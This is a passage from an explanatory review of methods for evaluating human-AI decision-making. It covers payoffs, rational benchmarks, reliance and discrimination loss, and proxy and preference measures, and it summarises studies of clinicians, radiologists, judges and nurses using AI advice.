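The best action can still turn out badly. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. If the forecast made the umbrella worth carrying, she chose well, and a researcher who scores her choice by whether it rained will wrongly count it as a mistake.

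### What participants have to know

Participants in an experiment need enough information to work out the best action in principle. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study that doesn't give them enough. People decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down an on-time one. They know that the model is right 80 percent of the time, and they see its confidence in each prediction. People who also see an explanation follow wrong advice more often, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

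But the researchers never told participants how often flights are late, or whether the confidence figure is equally reliable for "on time" and "late" predictions. Suppose that among predictions with 80 percent confidence, three quarters are "on time" and right 90 percent of the time, while the rest are "late" and right only 50 percent of the time, for an average of 80 percent. A participant who sees "late, 80 percent confident" has no way to know that the flight is just as likely to be on time. The researchers could fix this by giving a separate confidence figure for each kind of prediction. They could also show participants past flights, with the predictions and results, before the experiment starts.

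Real studies often have the same fault. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that participants were uncertain about, and all 39 research teams drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 experiments gave participants enough information to find the best response, and 3 of those 10 did so in only some of their conditions.

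The other experiments, if randomized, can still show that the AI made people more accurate, whatever the participants knew. But the researchers can't conclude that the unaided group decided badly or that the aided group relied on the AI too much, because they gave neither group a fair chance to do well.

Researchers should score participants by the same payoff that participants work for. Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly did this throughout, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. The one exception is when researchers ask for a probability and pay by a proper scoring rule, such as the squared score in Green and Chen's experiments. Under such a rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe, so researchers can work out afterwards which action each probability would justify under some other payoff.

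When participants have what they need, researchers can ask where they go wrong. A doctor at the clinic may start with a mistaken idea of how common fractures are, which Hullman and colleagues call prior loss. She may misread the X-ray or the mark (receiver loss), or read it correctly but change her estimate by too much or too little (updating loss). Or she may judge the risk well but choose the wrong action, perhaps because she is tired (optimization loss). Misunderstood instructions can cause any of these losses, so a test for one of them also tests, in part, whether participants understood the task.

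A fully specified task can still measure the wrong thing. In another imaginary study, participants look at an election forecast, say whether they would vote, and earn 25 cents if their candidate wins. The researchers favour the display that makes people's choices respond most to how close the race is. But participants' votes don't affect the simulated result, so voting doesn't improve their chance of earning the money. If the researchers added a cost for voting and explained how they produced the result, the best response would be never to vote. The experiment would then measure how many people misunderstood the rules rather than their political engagement.

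### The best possible score

A raw score means little until the researcher knows what score was possible. Suppose 100 patients at the clinic have X-rays that look normal to the doctor but get a mark from the software. Of these patients, 25 have a fracture: 20 of the 50 adults and 5 of the 50 children. The rate is lower in children because the software often mistakes the growth plate in a child's wrist, a band of cartilage that shows as a dark line, for a break. As before, a missed fracture is four times as bad as a needless splint, so a missed fracture adds 4 penalty points, a needless splint adds 1, and a correct decision adds none.

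Suppose a doctor knows the overall fracture rate but pays no attention to age. If she follows the software every time, she puts on 75 needless splints and loses 75 points. If she follows her own reading every time, she misses 25 fractures and loses 100. The better of these results is the rational baseline, the highest average payoff available without the extra information. If *S*(*a*, *θ*) is the payoff from action *a* in state *θ*, and E stands for an average, the baseline is

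*R*₀ = max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)].

Here it is −0.75 per patient, or −75 for all 100.

Now suppose she uses age as well. The chance of a fracture is 40 percent for an adult, which is above the 20 percent at which a splint becomes worthwhile, so she splints all 50 adults and 30 of the splints are needless. For a child the chance is 10 percent, so she splints none of them and misses 5 fractures, at a cost of 20 points. Her total loss is 50. This is the rational benchmark, the highest average payoff available to someone who makes the best use of the signal *v*:

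*R* = E[max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*) | *v*]].

The difference, *R* − *R*₀, is 25 points. Nobody can gain more than that from knowing the patient's age.

For Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, a baseline of the same kind is to answer 30 percent every time. People who had the tool scored about as well as that baseline.

The benchmark is an upper limit, and people may perform far below it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise distinguishes a signal's value to an ideal decision-maker from the performance of people who misread it or give it the wrong weight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measured this gap using data from an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. They calculated how much of the possible gain an ideal decision-maker could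 get from each set of judgments alone: about 65 percent from the AI's predictions, about 15 percent from people's unaided judgments, and about 30 percent from the judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions. Much of the information in the AI's predictions therefore did not reach the final decisions.

The same researchers tested whether the ceiling could help a developer choose between two equally accurate models. They had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. Both models were off by about 14 percent on average, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised from participants with meaningless labels, so it could add more than twice as much to what people already knew. On average, that model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other, a difference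 that could easily be due to chance. It did clearly better only when participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where the model had something to add. Without any explanation, people gained slightly more from the other model. A developer who had calculated the ceiling would therefore still need an experiment to find out which model helped people more.

### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

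Researchers usually say that people over-rely on an AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this mixes up following the AI too often overall with following it about as often as one should, but in the wrong cases.

They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker goes with the AI, and compare it with the share that would give the best average payoff. The ideal doctor at the clinic goes with the software for 50 of the 100 patients. Suppose the clinic's real doctors do so for 60 patients (40 adults and 20 children). These doctors put on 42 needless splints and miss 7 fractures, for a loss of 70 points.

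To divide the shortfall into parts, Guo and colleagues imagine someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real doctors do, but chooses the best cases in which to do so. She would splint all 50 adults and 10 of the children. She would apply 39 needless splints and miss 4 fractures, for a loss of 55. They call this score the mis-reliant rational benchmark.

| Way of deciding | Adults splinted | Children splinted | Points lost |
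|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the software | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follow it (rational baseline) | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| The clinic's doctors | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Best choice of 60 patients (mis-reliant benchmark) | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| Best use of age (rational benchmark) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Write *B* for the doctors' own score and *R*ₘ for the mis-reliant benchmark. Both losses are shares of the possible gain:

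reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 5/25 = 20 percent

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 15/25 = 60 percent

The doctors captured the remaining 20 percent, since they did 5 points better than the baseline.

The usual count would have exaggerated the doctors' over-reliance on the software. They followed wrong advice 42 times and rejected right advice only 7 times, but the ideal doctor also follows wrong advice for 30 adults, because a 40 percent risk justifies a splint. A manager who saw only the usual count might tell the doctors to be more sceptical, but she would do better to tell them that the software often mistakes growth plates for fractures.

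Guo and colleagues applied the split to published experiments, which changed the interpretation of some results. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, but explanations gave no further improvement, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting their judgments. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, whatever help participants received.

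The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each question has its own text, a calculation that treats the sample as the true distribution can amount to knowing in hindsight whether the human or the AI was right, which makes discrimination loss look too large. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases. Their method also assumes that people form their own judgment first and then choose between it and the AI's. It doesn't fit someone who settles on a price between the two estimates, or a chatbot user who had no opinion before the conversation.

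### Proxy tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle grade of test uses a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real decision, such as predicting a model's output. The theory is that people who understand an AI will also use it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this theory in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by running a proxy task and a real decision side by side.

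Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. For half the meals, it explained its judgment by showing four photographs of meals it considered similar, and for the other half, by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 others judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

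| | Proxy task | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed examples | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Correct with examples, when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Correct with ingredients, when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. Nothing in the proxy task's results suggested that examples would help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the real decision, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught fewer mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

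They suspect that attention explains the reversal. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answers, and they found examples less tiring to study. Someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up supports this. When 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, which forced them to consider the explanations, 8 preferred the examples, as in the proxy task.

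The proxy task was only partly misleading. Its participants happened to prefer the explanation that worked better when the AI was wrong. Neither the proxy task nor the real decision showed a difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. In the real decision, the 15-point advantage applied to only a quarter of the meals, so it added less than 4 points to the total. But the proxy task didn't show how people behave when the AI makes a mistake, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

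In the same data, people were right 46 percent of the time with no AI, 68 percent with recommendations alone and 74 percent with explanations as well. All three scores are below the rational baseline of 75 percent, which anyone could have reached by simply copying the AI.

Asking people to guess the AI's answer is a sensible task when their job requires it, as when an engineer has to anticipate a model's failures. For other uses, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision and how much it actually does.

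### Preference ratings

Chatbot developers rely heavily on another substitute, asking people which of two models they like better. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a careful example, the HUMAINE project. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, from groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and then said which was better, or declared a tie, on reasoning, communication style, fluidity, trust and safety, and overall.

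The researchers used these choices to score each model by the points it could expect from one match against each of the others, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. An unrepresentative set of volunteers could therefore easily put the wrong model first, even if the ranking is only meant to measure what people like.

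These ratings measure which model people prefer after a short conversation. That may be nearly all anyone needs to know if the purpose is entertainment or a pleasant writing style. But HUMAINE has no payoff in the sense used here. Nobody checked whether participants believed something false or made a better choice afterwards, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. About 13 percent of the conversations were about health, but only 2.2 percent of all conversations involved support for a decision.

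Participants seemed to have trouble judging some of the qualities that matter for decisions. They declared a tie 65 percent of the time on trust and safety, but only 10 percent of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to notice a difference. They recommend testing such qualities with special scenarios.

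The format also handicaps chatbots that interview the user, a kind that did well in the medical studies. HUMAINE sends every message to both models so that both face the same conversation. If one model asks whether a headache came on suddenly and the other asks about fever, the participant has to answer both in one message. Each model then receives the answer to the other's question, so the comparison can't fully reward a model for interviewing well.

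### When nobody agrees on the payoff

Everything so far requires a payoff that someone can write down, but judges and doctors work without an agreed one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. A sentencing judge considers retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so a researcher who scores the sentence only on that risk may mistake a difference in aims for an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider bail an easier case because the judge's aims are narrower.

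Even judges in the same place seem to weigh cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports on 21 judges in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of them, a simple flow chart could reproduce at least 85 percent of each judge's decisions from facts such as the defendant's age and pending cases. But a model trained on one judge could not accurately predict another's decisions. The judges may have valued the results differently or disagreed about the risks, and we can't tell which from their decisions alone.

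One response is to leave the payoff out of the experiment and let participants bring their own values, as they would in life. Hullman and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the experiment realistic, since people's goals in a paid study differ from their goals at work. A person who books real flights cares about getting to a wedding on time. In the experiment, some participants will imagine the wedding and others will think about their fee. The researcher can't tell these different interpretations of the task apart from real differences in values. Studying what people value is worthwhile, but researchers who do so shouldn't then grade the decisions.

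A better response is to calculate the results under a range of payoffs. The next table does this for the clinic, keeping the doctors' decisions fixed and varying how many needless splints are as bad as one missed fracture. The entries are points lost per 100 patients.

| Cost of a missed fracture | Always follow the software | Never follow it | The clinic's doctors | Best use of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
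| 1 | 75 | 25 | 49 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 56 | 40 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 63 | 45 |
| 4 | 75 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 6 | 75 | 150 | 84 | 60 |
| 10 | 75 | 250 | 112 | 75 |

The doctors do better than both simple rules only if a missed fracture is between about 2.3 and 4.7 times as bad as a needless splint. People who disagree about the exact figure but agree that it lies in that range can accept the same conclusion. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ideal doctor ignores the software for all these patients. If a missed fracture is 10 times as bad, she splints everyone, whatever their age. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the relative severity of the two errors when they analysed the bail trial in Dane County.

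Medicine has a standard version of this called decision-curve analysis. It scores a model by its net benefit at each threshold *t*, the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of a model for liver cancer patients, gives the formula as

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

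where *n* is the number of patients. At a threshold of 20 percent, each needless treatment cancels a quarter of a correct one, the same four-to-one ratio as at the clinic. The doctors there have a net benefit of 0.18 − 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.075, compared with 0.0625 for splinting everyone and zero for splinting nobody. The method is well established, but researchers often leave it out. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, it remains the exception there.

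Guo and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test to compare sources of information. If the state has two possible values and one source allows at least as high a payoff as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, then it is at least as useful for every possible payoff, and nobody has to agree on which payoff to use. Often, though, one source is better at low thresholds and the other at high ones, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the payoff.

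The bottom row of the clinic table counts doctors' mistakes using values they may not hold, since a doctor who thought a missed fracture ten times as bad as a needless splint would have used more splints. The row still shows how patients would fare if those values were correct. To judge the doctors themselves, a researcher could ask for their estimates of the risk under a proper scoring rule and work out which decisions those estimates imply at each threshold. But people don't always act on their own estimates. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and no fixed cut-off connected the two.

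Researchers can detect some mistakes without knowing a judge's values. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out conditions under which past decisions can reveal systematic prediction errors, and a statistical test for finding them. The difficulty is ruling out unusual preferences or private information as the explanation for a puzzling choice. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make such errors about the risk of misconduct before trial. The test can expose poor predictions, but it doesn't measure how much harm a detention does.

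Researchers can ask people directly how they weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between the two. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

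If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, detaining someone for a month is worthwhile only if it is expected to prevent at least one crime that serious. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of one widely used tool in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one such arrest. If preventing violence were the only reason for detention, the best policy would be to release everyone, and the tool would be worthless for this decision however well it ranked defendants.

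This conclusion may be too strong. Not every violent crime leads to an arrest, survey respondents were imagining or remembering both experiences, and the calculation leaves out fear in the community and the risk that a defendant will flee. Many people also feel that a defendant's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this view is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Anyone who still wants to discount the defendant's suffering can say by how much, and an evaluator can then score the tool using that figure.

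## How people respond to advice from an AI

After settling on a payoff, an evaluator next measures what people do with the AI's advice. People can make two kinds of error, following wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Most studies report only average accuracy with and without the AI, but very different behaviour can produce the same average.

This example uses another 100 patients at the invented clinic and assumes for now that a missed fracture and a needless splint are equally bad. The doctors alone decide correctly for 80 patients and the software alone for 90. Both are right about 74 patients and both are wrong about 4. They disagree about the other 22, of whom the software is right about 16 and the doctors about 6. If the doctors keep to their decision whenever the software agrees with them, its advice can change the result only for these 22 patients.

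| How the doctors handle the 22 disagreements | Right advice followed (of 16) | Wrong advice followed (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the software | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow it 12 times, in the wrong places | 6 | 6 | 80 |
| Always follow it | 16 | 6 | 90 |
| Follow it 12 times, in the right places | 12 | 0 | 92 |
| Follow it exactly when it is right | 16 | 0 | 96 |

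In the second row, the doctors change 12 decisions and gain nothing. Someone who saw only the average might think they had ignored the software. The doctors in the fourth row follow it just as often, and their final decisions match its advice for the same number of patients (90), but they do better than the software itself. In general,

change in accuracy = *a* × *r* − *h* × *w*,

where *a* is the share of cases in which only the AI is right and *r* is how often people follow it in those cases. Likewise, *h* is the share in which only the human is right and *w* is how often people follow the AI there. An evaluation needs to report *r* and *w* separately. Chang and colleagues did something close to this when they counted both the wrong answers that people corrected with a chatbot and the right answers that they spoiled.

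Comparing people's accuracy under right and wrong AI advice can overstate over-reliance, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. A better test compares people with and without the advice on the same cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction. Their accuracy on those cases was about the same when they saw the wrong prediction.

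### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put different measures of performance on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

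On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which Vaccaro and colleagues call "augmentation". But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no "synergy", their term for an improvement on both.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both tasks below.

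| Percent correct | Human-alone | AI-alone | Human-with-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, and the scores on two tasks fit this. Participants averaged 69 percent on the hotel reviews. They could have done that by following the AI in a random 78 percent of disagreements, so the score is not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. On the bird task, they averaged 90 percent. Following the AI at random could not have taken them above 81 percent, so they must have been able to tell when to follow it.

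The result also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 results, too few to rule out zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Perhaps creation tasks let people supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks one of the two answers. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

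Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in studies that included explanations and in those that divided the work between the person and the AI. The researchers treat these associations as leads for new experiments, since they tested many factors and the studies differ in other ways.

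Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new review measured the AI alone, so the comparison between the human-AI pair and the better of the two working alone rests on those. Removing 8 outlying experiments shrinks that effect to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to pick one that was high by chance. In the comparison with people alone, small experiments showed larger gains than big ones, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

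A pooled average is barely informative yet about how clinicians perform with language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them used a combined score for diagnosis and management, and clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher on average than without one. But the researchers would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

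### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

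The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists paid attention to its estimates, since seeing them cut the average distance between their own estimates and the AI's by 18.3 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a disease was absent, and got worse when the estimate was uncertain. The estimate also helped radiologists on cases where they would otherwise have been unsure, and made them worse on cases where they would have been confident that the patient was healthy.

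An ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with more information, because she can always ignore it. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how they combined the AI's estimate with their own:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds).

A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the disease than if not. An ideal reader gives both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* equal 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

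Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10 percent, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present. She should raise her estimate to about 31 percent, or odds of 4 to 9. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and her own estimate full weight, she raises it only to about 14 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. She loses much of the benefit of good advice, but neglect on its own can't explain why some readings got worse, because even a small move toward the correct estimate is an improvement.

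The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's output as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. Suppose the radiologist noticed a faint shadow and had already allowed for it in her 10 percent estimate. If the AI's estimate is higher because of the same shadow, it tells her little she didn't know, and she shouldn't change her estimate much. If the AI's estimate accounts for the shadow and is still uncertain, that may even be a reason to lower hers. In 22.5 percent of the assessments, treating the two as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI reduced accuracy. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the first mistake but make the second worse.

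### Physicians with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

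The median score in the trial was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Some of the physicians may never have received the answers that scored 92 percent when GPT-4 worked alone, so the trial doesn't show that they rejected good advice. For the AI-alone score, the researchers developed their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds and gave it the full case. The physicians typed whatever they liked, often with little experience of chatbots. Similarly, the Oxford participants often didn't get the right condition from their chatbots.

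*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a workflow redesigned with this problem in mind. Seventy physicians pasted each case into a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first and pasted in their answers too, and the AI then gave its own analysis, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticized both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 percent (90 in the abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's score.

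This suggests that how the physicians used the chatbot accounts for much of the missing benefit in the earlier trial. But the 75 percent baseline is the second group's own first answers, so their improvement includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it, which would make it less likely to catch the physician's mistakes.

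The benefit may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time could explain some of the gain, since a physician who thinks for longer may do better even without AI.

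### Overrides at work

In a hospital or court, people override advice for reasons that a laboratory task may leave out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none. The overall rejection rate fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year.

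That decline might mean that radiologists had learned to trust a good tool or that they had stopped checking it, and agreement rates can't distinguish the two. Mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists caught the AI's errors.

Screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether a report needs investigation. For a time, a software fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. Screeners also know what the caller reported, so they may have noticed that a score didn't fit.

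Judges may override a risk score even when it is accurate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long shown young people leniency because they consider them less to blame. A test that scored sentences only by reoffending would count this leniency as under-reliance, which is another case of the omitted payoff problem.

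Overrides can also add bias. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied Kentucky's mandatory pretrial risk scores. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Bias in a tool's recommendations can combine with bias in how judges respond to them. Suppose a hypothetical tool recommends release for 80 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants, and judges detain everyone else. If the judges also refuse release to 10 percent of the white defendants and 20 percent of the Black defendants whom the tool would release, 72 white and 56 Black defendants go free, and the gap grows from 10 people to 16. If the judges instead refuse release to 20 percent of those white defendants and 10 percent of those Black defendants, 64 white and 63 Black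 defendants go free, and the gap almost disappears. An audit of the tool would find a gap of 10 in both cases. Equal release rates aren't necessarily fair, since the groups may differ in relevant ways, but an evaluator can't judge the fairness of the decisions from the tool's recommendations alone.

### Varying the quality of the advice

Serious errors by a good AI may be too rare for an ordinary trial to show how people respond to them. Experimenters can address this by choosing cases on which the AI does badly. The developers of one such method, Joint Activity Testing, describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They have people work through cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and analyse the results by the AI's level of performance.

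In their largest example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, with the AI's highlights on the patient's data, or with both. The study measured how well their ratings separated the patients who had emergencies from those who didn't. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67 percent better with the AI's best predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with its most misleading ones.

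On such a scale, a fall of 100 percent means participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the other patients. The AI misled them even on cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so their own skill didn't protect them. The highlights didn't help them notice bad predictions either.

The average result of a test like this depends on which cases the researchers choose. The middle of each range is a gain of 60 percent with the best advice and a loss of 108 percent with the most misleading. If one case in ten came with the most misleading advice and the rest with the best, the average would be a gain of about 43 percent. If four in ten were misleading, people would do about 7 percent worse than without the tool. Researchers can't tell from ten selected cases how often bad advice will occur in practice.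 A hospital would have to estimate that from its own patients and weight the results accordingly. It might also refuse the tool, whatever the average, if the worst cases involve patients dying unnoticed.

Wrong advice affects experienced professionals as well as students. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, trusting its suggestions too much even when they were wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance when the AI made suggestions during a simulated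 consultation.

How much people gain from an AI's advice can depend on their expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of that benefit disappeared, and making the model reason for longer didn't restore it. A trial would have found no benefit if it had recruited only specialists, and would have missed the danger of biased answers if it had recruited only less-experienced physicians and given them good advice.

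Errors on one task can also affect how people use the AI for another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 online participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. They received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other themselves, and they could hand either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people used it less for the easier one, although its predictions for that crop were as good as before. When it erred on the easier crop, they used it more for the harder one.

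Whether they gained or lost from this depended on which crop the AI happened to get wrong. Trials should therefore include all the functions a product's users will see. Radiologists who find that an AI is bad at spotting rare diseases may start to ignore it on common ones, and a trial limited to common diseases would not reveal this.

### Should the AI decide alone?

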